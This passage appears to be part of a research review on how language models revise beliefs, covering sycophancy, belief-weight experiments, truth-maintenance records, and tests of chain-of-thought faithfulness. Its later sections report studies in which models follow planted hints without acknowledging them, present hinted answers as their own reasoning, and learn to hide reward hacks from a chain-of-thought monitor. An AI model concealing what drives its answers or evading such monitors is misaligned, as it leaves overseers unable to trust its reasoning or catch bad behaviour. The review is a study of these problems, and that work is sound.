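Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, at 55.2%. It identified 92% of the simpler changes when asked, but rejected the false assumption in a question in only 30% of the same scenarios. So it could usually draw the right conclusion from the new fact, but often didn't apply it when a question's wording suggested otherwise.

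Software that stores and retrieves memories didn't solve the problem. The best existing system tested, LightMem, retrieved the new fact for 77.5% of the questions worded as if the old one were still true. It still gave a bad answer to 99% of those. A prototype that checks which old memories are out of date as new ones arrive did much better. The next section covers such remedies.

Some of the indirect scenarios require more certainty than the evidence supports. In one, a user who said he was used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in his boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark treats this as showing that he no longer lives in Portland, but he might be on holiday. A careful reasoner would only lower its confidence and perhaps ask him. Reasonable caution may therefore explain some of the low scores on such cases, but it can't explain the failures on simpler changes.

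### Telling evidence from social pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. It can look like a proper belief update, because in both cases the model changes its answer after someone objects. To tell them apart, we have to ask how much evidence the objection contained.

In principle, Bayes' rule determines how much a model should change its confidence when someone disagrees. Suppose a hospital's model is 70% confident that a patient has reflux, and the doctor objects. If she objects to 80% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones, her objection is four times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong, and the model's confidence should fall to about 37%. If she instead asks "are you sure?" after every diagnosis, the question carries no information and the confidence should stay at 70%. Repeating an objection more angrily adds information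 only if she tends to get angrier when the diagnosis is wrong.

A good test of social influence keeps the evidence the same and changes only the social setting. Samanta and colleagues did this with 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models either read the facts in neutral segments or received the same facts from a simulated user playing the person who wrote the post. They gave a lower probability that the user was at fault in the conversations than in the neutral version. The largest models corrected most of this difference as they received more evidence, while the smaller ones tended to keep it.

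The bias made models less accurate when the user was at fault and more accurate when the user wasn't. For most models, the two effects largely cancelled out in the overall error. Whether the user was defensive or apologetic made little difference to the verdict, but models offered more reassurance to users who blamed themselves, even when the blame was deserved.

Flattery may be only part of the explanation. The conversation also contained the model's earlier replies, so the model may have been sticking to the sympathetic things it had said, as Gemma stuck to its visible answers. In the triage test, conversation made five of the seven models assign a significantly lower probability to the correct urgency, even when the patient described the symptoms accurately and neutrally.

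Kumaran and colleagues also doubt that sycophancy explains their results. They would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but theirs overweighted only disagreement. The advice also came from another model, not the user. They suggest that training on human preferences may still have made models too deferential to any objection. Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments suggest the same weakness, since their untrained Qwen3-8B kept only about half of its right answers when given wrong objections.

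Entrenchment and sycophancy can exist in the same model. He and colleagues tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for being too sycophantic. Its entrenchment score on the Reddit opinions was 0.070, close to the 0.067 of a later version, though the prompts differed. The test had no user for the model to please, so we wouldn't expect it to detect sycophancy.

Models can also influence users' views. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, in which a user's view changes because of new evidence, from drift, in which it changes because the model keeps nudging. Its benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories with a log of when real evidence appeared. The paper reports that models which adapted most to the user were bad at resisting drift, while those that kept closest to the facts missed genuine changes in the user's views. It tested older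 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but any attempt to reduce sycophancy faces the same trade-off between yielding too easily and responding too little to the user.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

All these tests compare a model's confidence before and after it sees evidence. But two reasoners with equal confidence shouldn't always change it by the same amount. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both give heads a probability of 0.50. If the next toss is heads, the first should raise that to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, because more evidence already supports the second estimate.

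Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief. They call the number of new observations that it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they give a model some evidence about a coin, add 16 new tosses, and see how the old and new evidence share control of the answer:

weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old evidence ÷ influence of the new)

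A model's belief based on 64 coin tosses should have a weight of 64, whether the model read the tosses one by one or in a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails". But across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 when they read the tosses one by one and from 9 to 151 when they read the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Suppose 12 of the 16 new tosses are heads. Starting from an even record of 64 tosses, the estimate should rise from 0.50 to 0.55. A model that treated the record as 9 tosses would rise to about 0.65, and one that treated it as 151 would rise to 0.52. All three estimates were 0.50 before the new tosses, so asking for them then would not have revealed the difference.

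In five of the six models that the researchers could run themselves, a record and a summary that had produced nearly the same estimate led to different estimates after the same new coin tosses. The estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record in four of these models, while in the fifth the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far. The wording of the question also affected how much weight the largest model gave the same summary. It treated the summary as equivalent to 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, and to 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

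Li and colleagues propose that these models work out the answer afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. A summary would then let them read off the proportion of heads without considering the number of tosses. This would explain why reasoning helped so much. When three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

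Some current commercial models do better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although Opus always reasons before it answers, and the replies don't reveal whether Gemini did too. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Coin tosses are also unusually easy to count. Clinical notes contain evidence of different kinds and strengths, and a human or model who reads only "probably reflux, 70%" in a handover note can't tell whether one normal blood test should change that number a little or a lot.

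## Keeping conclusions and reasons up to date

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a reasoner should have after new evidence, but it doesn't track which conclusions depend on which evidence. Someone who learns that an old test was invalid has to find every conclusion that relied on it. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that does this by storing each belief with the reasons for it. When a reason no longer holds, the program revises only the beliefs affected.

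### Beliefs stored with their supports

In Doyle's system, each belief has a set of justifications, and each justification lists the other beliefs it relies on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. "Out" means the system has no good reason to hold the belief, not that the belief is false. When a belief changes status, the system follows the links to the beliefs that depend on it and relabels them too.

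Suppose engineers are deciding whether to open a repaired bridge. In a load test, the deck carried 60 tonnes without lasting damage, and an inspection found no cracks in the welds. A week later, the testing company withdraws the load test results because the gauges were faulty.

| Claim | Rests on | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The deck carried 60 tonnes without damage | The load test | Out |
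| The deck is strong enough for traffic | The deck carried 60 tonnes | Out |
| The welds are sound | The inspection | In |
| The bridge may open | The deck is strong enough, and the welds are sound | Out |
| Buses can cross from Monday | The bridge may open | Out |
| The welders have finished their work | The welds are sound | In |

The revised rationale should read something like, "We can't yet say that the bridge may open. The inspection found sound welds, but we have no valid measurement of how much weight the deck can carry. A new load test would provide one." This version still relies on the inspection but no longer on the earlier load test. It also avoids calling the bridge weak, because faulty gauges aren't evidence of weakness. An engineer who read only "do not open" might order repairs that the bridge doesn't need.

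Now suppose that someone had also calculated the deck's strength from the design drawings. The claim that the deck is strong enough then has a second justification, so both it and the claim that the bridge may open stay in. But the rationale must now cite the calculation instead of the test. A model that revised its reasons only when its conclusion changed would keep citing the faulty test.

A justification in Doyle's system can also rely on the absence of a belief. "Lorries may cross" could hold as long as nobody has set a weight limit, and would go out when someone did. The system keeps beliefs that are out, along with their justifications, so it can restore the old conclusions without deriving them again if the testing company finds that its gauges worked after all.

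### What language models make harder

Doyle's system received beliefs and justifications in an exact form from another program. A language model writes prose, and a vague claim such as "the bridge is in good condition" could rest on the load test, the inspection or both. Even when a model lists its reasons, how they combine may be unclear. Someone who reads "The bridge may open because it passed a load test and an inspection" can't tell whether either one alone would have been enough.

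Earlier text also stays in the model's context, which is all the text it reads before writing the next token. A message withdrawing the load test doesn't remove the test report or the paragraphs the model wrote while relying on it. The experiments in the previous section suggest that such text still affects the model's answers, since models stuck with their visible answers and often accepted outdated assumptions even after retrieving the new fact. Adding a correction to the context is therefore less reliable than removing the claim from a list of active beliefs.

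Doyle's labels also have no degrees, though most evidence only makes a conclusion more or less likely. Recent systems keep explicit records but attach numbers to them, and use a language model to read the evidence or write the replies.

### Adding up arguments

In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for simulated debates, in which language models imitate people discussing topics such as compulsory voting. When an ordinary model's position shifts, researchers can't tell whether an argument persuaded it or it merely drifted towards its partner's view. The Belief Engine therefore calculates the position outside the model.

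For each message, a language model extracts the separate claims and labels each one as for or against the proposal. Each claim also gets a strength between 0 and 1. If a new claim nearly repeats an active one on the same side, the engine keeps the stronger of the two active and archives the other. It then adds up the active claims:

L = sum of ± ln(1 + strength × weight)

Claims in favour count as positive and claims against as negative. L is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to L multiplies the odds. The weight depends on when the claim arrived. Claims that the debater started with get a weight called anchoring, and later ones get a weight called uptake. High anchoring makes a debater stubborn, and high uptake makes it responsive. The engine converts the odds to a stance between −1 (opposed) and +1 (in favour):

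stance = (odds − 1) ÷ (odds + 1)

It then instructs the language model to write a reply that expresses this stance.

Suppose the engine gave the load test a strength of 0.8 and the inspection 0.6, both with a weight of 1. The odds in favour of opening the bridge would be 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88, and the stance would be +0.48. Without the load test, the odds would be 1.6 and the stance +0.23, so the engine would still favour opening a bridge whose strength nobody had measured. Combining arguments this way suits a debate, where each argument can contribute separately, but it can't express that opening the bridge requires both the load test and the inspection.

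The engine also has no step for withdrawing evidence. It archives a claim only when it nearly repeats another on the same side. The news about the gauges would therefore presumably enter as a new argument against opening, and the load test would stay active. In an early version, even archiving a claim didn't remove its effect on the stance. The current version fixes this by recalculating the stance from the active claims each time.

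Yang and colleagues used the early version to test the two settings. GPT-4o-mini began strongly in favour of compulsory voting, at about +0.93, and was given opposing arguments for 15 rounds. It finished at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. When they varied anchoring instead, from 0.2 to 1, the final stance ranged from −0.37 to +0.80. In a separate test on ten topics, another model judged the stance of each reply without seeing the assigned number. Its judgments had a 0.96 correlation with the assigned stances, so the replies did reflect the stances the engine set.

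In another experiment, two debaters started with stances of +0.75 and −0.75. With the engine, they finished 0.53 apart on average, compared with 1.12 when they were only prompted to reconsider their stance after each message. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the engine reasons better. Two debaters can converge on a false claim, and the researchers chose the rule that made them converge.

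They also compared the engine with 2,495 people who had stated their opinions before and after an online discussion. Given the messages each person received, the engine predicted the final opinions with a typical error of 0.466. Assuming nobody had changed their mind gave an error of 0.489, which is nearly as good because 1,379 people hadn't. Another 400 had moved against the balance of the arguments the engine extracted. The engine did much better on people who moved with the arguments, with an error of 0.395 compared with 0.718, but the researchers could identify those people only from their final opinions.

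### Beliefs that must pass a test

A debate about whether voting should be compulsory can't show whether explicit records make a model more accurate, because nobody can look up the answer. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies beliefs that an agent can check by acting. Its agents do household chores, open locked doors and run laboratory experiments in simulated worlds. Each belief is a rule of the form "if condition C holds and I do A, then Y will happen".

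Before each action, the language model predicts the result. If the prediction is wrong, EvoBelief proposes one or more rules that would explain what happened. A new rule can prompt an experiment, but it can't guide the agent's ordinary actions until it has enough support. In most of the simulated worlds, this means support from at least two different objects in at least two separate tasks. The surprise that prompted the rule is never enough by itself. Before each test, the system fixes what would count for and against the rule, so it can't reinterpret the result afterwards. An unclear result counts as neither. A success that came from following a rule doesn't count as new support for that rule, which guards against a belief confirming itself.

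If a rule fails, EvoBelief first narrows it to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule can no longer guide actions, though it can regain that role. If repeated failures leave no supporting evidence, the system retires the rule. The system cites the observations behind each change and never deletes old entries.

One task was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. A comparison agent with no learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, which had no effect, and it never recovered. EvoBelief had learned from cooling bread and lettuce that the agent must be standing at the open fridge to cool something, so it went there first and finished in ten decisions.

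The closest parallel to the withdrawn load test comes from a game in which a blue key opens a door for the first 20 episodes, after which only a green key works. Nobody tells the agent about the switch. In one run, the blue-key rule failed at the start of episodes 21 and 22. EvoBelief then stopped relying on evidence from before the switch and confirmed a green-key rule in episode 26. Across runs the researchers had kept out of development, it completed 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent with no learned rules.

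That gap is so large partly because Wang and colleagues designed those games to contradict what a language model would expect. In an easier version, the comparison agent solved about half of the episodes and EvoBelief about 80%. On the household tasks, learned rules raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 44.8% to 76.1%. EvoBelief had a smaller advantage over WorldEvolver, which also learns from failed predictions. When both agents could look up what had happened in earlier tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 76.9% of the household tasks with EvoBelief and 72.4% with WorldEvolver, a difference that could be due to chance. In the simulated science laboratory, none of the four differences between them was statistically significant.

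It isn't clear that requiring repeated confirmation helped. In the door games, the success rate was 68.3% when a rule could guide actions after a single supporting result, compared with 69.6% for the full system. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect in those games, so a second test adds little. Repeated testing would probably matter more in medicine, where a patient can get better by chance. The experiments were essential, however, as success in the development games fell from 79.2% to 0.4% without them.

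The language model that proposes actions never sees the learned rules and isn't told when a rule has overridden its choice. An explanation written by the model would therefore probably leave out the reason for the action, which the record includes.

### Passing doubts from one model to another

In long tasks, one model often hands work to another. If the first writes "probably reflux" and the second treats the diagnosis as certain, the second may not weigh later evidence fairly. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on a compact record instead of a written account of every doubt, which would help but would get longer at each step.

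The first model's record lists the possible answers with a probability for each. It also includes 64 numbers per answer, which summarise the model's internal activity when it considered that answer. When new evidence arrives, LProp updates the probabilities in two steps:

mixture = (1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from the new evidence alone

new probability ∝ mixture × exp(ρ)

LProp leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small trained network to set α, which controls how much the new evidence counts, and ρ, which adjusts each answer up or down. The symbol ∝ means that LProp rescales the results to add up to 1.

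Suppose the first model assigns probabilities of 70% to reflux, 20% to a heart attack and 10% to a lung clot. Based on the second blood test alone, the probabilities would be 30%, 60% and 10%. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 50%, 40% and 10%. If ρ is −0.5 for reflux, +0.5 for a heart attack and 0 for a lung clot, the final probabilities are about 29%, 62% and 9%.

Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other methods on four sets of questions, using two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the best score from the other methods before the arrow and LProp's score after it. Answers on HotpotQA get partial credit for wording that overlaps with the right answer.

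| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 78.7% → 83.1% | 71.9% → 80.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 67.5% → 72.5% | 59.2% → 65.0% |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.2% → 89.5% | 46.8% → 58.9% |
| HotpotQA (open-ended) | 51.3% → 52.5% | 29.0% → 40.2% |

LProp was ahead in every case, though only slightly in two. It also used 61% fewer tokens on average than AUQ, a method in which the model writes out its doubts and reflects on them. But LProp had trained on hundreds or thousands of similar questions, so some of its advantage may come from that training. In addition, three of the four methods it was compared with were designed only to measure uncertainty, and the researchers added a single round of reflection so that these methods could revise answers.

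A fairer test varied what the first model passed on. With Qwen3-8B, LProp fixed more wrong answers than versions that passed on only the probabilities or a text summary of up to 128 tokens. On StrategyQA, a version that didn't update the 64 numbers fixed slightly more wrong answers than LProp, but it also changed many more right answers to wrong ones.

LProp can't add an answer to the list. If the patient has an inflamed heart muscle and the first model didn't list it, LProp can't choose it, whatever evidence comes later. On the open-ended questions, an "other" category could gain probability, but the system couldn't select it as an answer. LProp also updates the conclusion without producing a rationale. A doctor could see the probability of reflux fall from 70% to 29% but couldn't tell why from the 64 numbers.

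### Training a model to imitate an ideal updater

Developers can also train the model itself to update its conclusions better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained models to recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the user wanted. The user's preferences stay the same, so the model can learn from earlier choices.

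A program can calculate the ideal response for this task. It assigns a probability to every possible combination of preferences, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the user. Ordinary training would teach the model to name the flight the user wanted, but Bayesian teaching trains it to name the flight the program recommends, even if the user wanted another one. In the fifth round, after seeing four choices, the program still picks the wrong flight 19% of the time.

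Learning from an ideal updater's recommendations helps a model even though they are sometimes wrong and the right answers are available. One likely reason is that the right answer can depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. After one choice, a model may have no way to work out that the user hates stopovers, so training on the right answer would partly reward guessing. The ideal updater's recommendation depends only on evidence the model has also seen.

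Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared the two kinds of training, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the ideal updater's recommendations agreed with the ideal updater 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the right answers. The original model did little better than chance. This measure favours the version trained on recommendations, because it had learned to imitate the ideal updater, but that version's errors were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the ideal updater, it gave an average probability of 17% to the flight the ideal updater ranked last, compared with 26% for the answer-trained version.

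The researchers also trained simple programs, called probes, to read the user's likely preferences from a model's internal activity, then calculated the best flight from those preferences. For the Bayes-trained version, the calculated flights agreed with the ideal updater 86% of the time, close to the 84% for the model's own choices. For the answer-trained version, they agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own choices. The answer-trained version therefore seems to have held useful information about the user that its choices didn't fully reflect.

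The researchers tested whether the models used these beliefs by replacing the internal activity that represented a preference, then checking whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayes-trained version was correct 77% of the time and the answer-trained version 52%, which is close to chance. Giving the answer-trained version the other model's beliefs raised its score to 61%, so both its beliefs and how it used them needed to improve.

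The Bayes-trained version was still overconfident. It gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, compared with 46% for the ideal updater, and it made most of its errors when the ideal updater was unsure. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it uses its beliefs roughly as well as their quality allows, so the remaining errors come mainly from the beliefs themselves.

The evidence on transfer is limited. Changing the order of the user's earlier choices or making one of them random had no significant effect on accuracy, but making three random lowered it. These are all variations on the training task. The study didn't test the models on a different task, and it leaves open whether the findings apply to less structured problems. Bayesian teaching also needs an ideal updater for the model to imitate, and nobody can calculate the ideal updates for most diagnoses or for the bridge.

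### Choosing between records and training

Explicit records require extra work whenever evidence arrives, but they can reduce the total work. In the door games, EvoBelief made about eight or nine model calls per decision, but it finished sooner than the agent with no learned rules, so it made 98 calls per episode compared with 178. A Bayes-trained model takes no more compute to run than the original. The extra compute is used beforehand to calculate the ideal recommendations and train on them.

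Records are much easier to inspect and correct than the inside of a trained model. With the Belief Engine or EvoBelief, a reviewer can find the claim behind a change and check where it came from. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that changing a belief in one place inside a trained model had no effect on the recommendation. To change the recommendation, they had to alter the model's activity across eight layers and 33 tokens, and even that replaced a whole preference. Nobody knows how to remove the effect of one withdrawn observation inside a model.

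But turning text into claims introduces errors into the record. Yang and colleagues gave the Belief Engine's extractor 100 short texts, each containing a single argument. It found no claims in three of them and split 20 into several claims. It put the strongest claim on the correct side in 94 of the 97 texts where it found any. Real messages are longer and less clear, so the extractor would probably do worse on them.

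Splitting an argument can make it count more than once. An argument with a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 1 multiplies the odds by 1.8. If the extractor splits it into two claims of that strength, and they differ enough that they aren't caught as duplicates, they multiply the odds by 3.24. In one set of debates, the extractor found an average of 6.34 claims per message. Storing these separately, rather than as one claim per message, reduced the final gap between debaters by 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2. This was by far the largest effect of any component that Yang and colleagues tested, so how the extractor divides a message can largely determine a debater's final position.

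The strength scores have problems too. When a language model assigned them, they barely correlated (0.09) with people's ratings of the same arguments. A program trained on such ratings did much better (0.72), though the test arguments came from the same collection as its training data. Even an accurate rating of an argument's quality doesn't measure how much the argument should change anyone's mind.

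EvoBelief avoids most of these errors because the results in its simulated worlds come in predictable forms. Ordinary code can turn most of these results into claims, but the researchers had to adapt the system to each world. Clinical notes and engineers' emails are much less regular, so a language model would have to extract the claims and someone would have to check the important ones.

For a decision like opening the bridge, it makes sense to keep an explicit record of the supporting claims and have the engineers confirm which are essential. The model could then write its rationale from the active claims alone, without seeing the withdrawn report. None of these studies tested this procedure. A direct test would be to withdraw one piece of evidence and check whether the model's next rationale stops relying on it, even when the conclusion should stay the same.

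## Testing whether stated reasons drive the answer

Suppose a model recommends opening a repaired bridge and cites the load test. The engineers withdraw the test, and the model still recommends opening, but its new rationale cites a calculation from the design drawings. That calculation may now be the basis for the recommendation, but the rationale would look the same if the model had favoured opening all along because the file mentions that the mayor has announced an opening date, and had found another reason when the first one failed.

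Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the answer. A rationale can be correct, relevant and up to date without being faithful. Keeping an explicit record of claims doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model can write its reasons from the record and still choose its answer for some other reason. To find out what drives the answer, researchers have to change a possible influence on it and see whether the answer changes.

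### Changing the evidence and watching the answer

The researcher starts with a model's saved answer and rationale, and notes which facts the model gave as reasons and which it called irrelevant. The researcher then makes copies of the question, changing one fact in each. In one copy, the researcher removes or reverses the evidence the model cited, and in another, changes a fact the model dismissed. The model answers each copy in a new session, because it might stick to an earlier answer if it could see one. It also answers the original question again, to show how often its answer changes by chance.

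For example, imagine 100 bridge files in which the model recommended opening, cited a successful load test, and said that the announced opening date was irrelevant. No file contains any other evidence of the deck's strength, so a failed load test should always keep the bridge closed. The results might be:

| Version of the file | Recommendation changed | Rationale discussed the edit |
|---|---|---|
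| Original, run again | 4 of 100 | No edit |
| Load test failed | 30 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Opening date removed | 44 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Reversing the load test result changed 26 recommendations and removing the date changed 40, after subtracting the four changes expected by chance. So the date mattered more than the evidence the model cited. Someone reading only the rationales would have missed this, because 95 of them discussed the failed test. In at least 65 files, the model discussed the failure and still recommended opening.

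A rationale can be faithful even if the answer stays the same after the cited evidence is removed. If a file also contained a sound calculation of the deck's strength, the model could have good reason to keep its recommendation without the load test. In that case, it helps to remove both pieces of evidence together, or to measure the model's confidence, which may fall even if the answer stays the same. A changed answer shows that the load test mattered, but the model might have reacted to the word "failed" without considering what the failure meant.

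Researchers can also edit the chain of thought instead of the evidence. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

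### Planting a hint

Most tests of faithfulness add information to the prompt instead of removing it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also found that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

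Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

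Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of the claims about their own earlier answers. The last rate is a problem for self-audits, where a model's earlier answer is usually in view and often affects the next one.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Possible reasons include Young's more explicit hints, changes to the model since Anthropic's test, and different judging criteria. Scores depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, another language model, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any mention of the hint that matched a list of phrases as faithful, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. Qwen3.5-27B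 ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness under the second method, at 98.9%, but seventh under the main judge, at 68.3%. The two methods score a chain of thought differently when it mentions the professor in the hint but presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

Young also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained words related to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so a short reply may have left out every reason, not just the hint. Even so, a doctor who sees only the final reply would often see no mention of the hint.

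Some researchers dispute what these tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any explanation leaves out part of the process behind it. If a hint makes a model reconsider an option, and the model then finds real arguments for it, those arguments may have contributed to the answer even though the model never mentions the hint. The omission therefore shows that the rationale is incomplete, but not that the stated reasons had no effect. Showing that would require removing those reasons and checking whether the answer changes.

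### Hints that take work to use

A model can copy an answer letter from a hint without writing anything down. In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that simple hints are therefore a poor guide to more serious misbehaviour. If using a hint takes several steps that the model can't do without writing them down, those steps have to appear in the chain of thought, where a reader can see them. The researchers found this pattern in Google's Gemini models.

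In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the test on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint was a block of data above the question that marked a wrong answer as correct. The complex hint gave the wrong answer as a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

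For each model, Dhoot and colleagues measured how often it followed a hint to a wrong option without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference was positive for every model, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The largest difference was 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always showed the calculation.

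The original study included questions that the models couldn't answer. A model that doesn't know the answer may take a hint it would otherwise ignore, so Dhoot and colleagues gave each model 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. In a check on Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved the rate of following complex hints and barely changed the rate for simple ones. Without the filter, the rate for complex hints was close to that in the original study, so the models there probably followed some complex hints only because they didn't know the answer.

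The results support the original finding, but they don't show that models revealed their calculations because they had to write them out to work out the hints. To test that, Dhoot and colleagues measured how accurately each model could work out a hint with and without a chain of thought. The benefit of a chain of thought depended on both the model and the task. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on large multiplications by 44 to 56 points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Models mostly didn't follow hints silently even when they could work them out silently, which suggests that necessity isn't the whole explanation. The rate of unacknowledged following never rose above 30% for any combination of model and type of hint, including those where the model could do the calculation without writing out the steps.

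So the openness seems to be partly a habit, which training could change. Writing out a suspicious calculation may also make a model less willing to act on it, and the experiment can't distinguish this reluctance from an inability to do the calculation. The standard of openness also differed by type of hint. The model had to refer to the supplied answer or openly rely on it when the hint was simple, but only had to show the calculation when the hint was complex, even if it didn't say the calculation was the reason for its choice.

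### What training does to the rationale

Dhoot and colleagues also tested OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, at four stages of training. The first version had learned only to predict text, and its results were too erratic to interpret. The next version, which had learned to imitate worked examples, followed simple hints on 19% of questions and concealed this in 43% of those cases. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint gave a different answer, and wrote that it would go with the hint anyway.

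The third version was also trained on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. It followed hints less often (15%) but concealed this in a larger share of cases (57%). It tended to look for an argument that led to the hinted answer and present it as its own, without admitting the conflict. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered the rate of following hints to 10% and left the rate of concealment about the same, at 51%.

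This is what we would expect if training rewarded reasoning that reads well. A tidy derivation of B looks better than the honest "I calculated C, but the key says B, so B", though it tells the reader less. But the experiment covers only one family of models and doesn't identify what in the preferred responses caused the change. "Concealed" is also a strong word for some of these cases. In the final version, 76% of the chains of thought counted as concealing the hint still named the data block that contained it, which might have made an attentive reader suspicious.

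Stronger evidence that grading the reasoning can backfire comes from work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, which Dhoot and colleagues cite. It found that training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can make the reasoning obscure while the bad behaviour continues. The incentive is easy to see in the earlier example of a hard programming task, where an honest attempt passes 10% of the time and a hack fools the grader 50% of the time. Suppose developers now subtract 1 point whenever the chain of thought mentions a hack:

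| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.1 |
| Hacks and says so in its reasoning | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Hacks and doesn't mention it | 0.5 |

The penalty was meant to stop the hacking, but the model's best strategy is to keep hacking without mentioning it in the chain of thought. The developers then have less evidence of the behaviour than they had before the penalty, when a reader could have found the hack in the chain of thought.

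The main argument for leaving the chain of thought out of grading is that a reward based only on the answer gives a model no direct reason to hide anything. Such a reward also gives the model no reason to explain itself honestly, so ungraded reasoning may still be unfaithful. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

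Leaving the reasoning ungraded gives up a useful training signal. Young cites work by Lightman and colleagues, which found that grading each step of a mathematical solution trained models better than grading only the result. DeepSeek's proof-writing model also improved by learning from a verifier that read its proofs. Developers can keep much of this benefit by grading the finished proof or the rationale that the user sees, but not the working that precedes it. OpenAI applies a similar principle to confessions, which it rewards separately and only for honesty. The separation may be imperfect because the same model writes both texts, so habits learned in one could spread to the other.

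### Whether a model can notice its own internal states

A model that leaves a hint out of its rationale may be hiding the hint's influence, or it may not have detected that influence. Hint tests can't distinguish these cases because researchers don't know what the model could have reported about its own processing. In introspection experiments, researchers address this by putting a known state into the model and asking whether the model detects it.

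Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to neurosurgery. Lindsey found the pattern for a concept such as "all capitals" by recording the model's internal activity while it read text in capitals, then subtracting its activity on similar ordinary text. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

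When a concept was injected at the best strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, the models in ordinary use never reported one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection at the start of its reply, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

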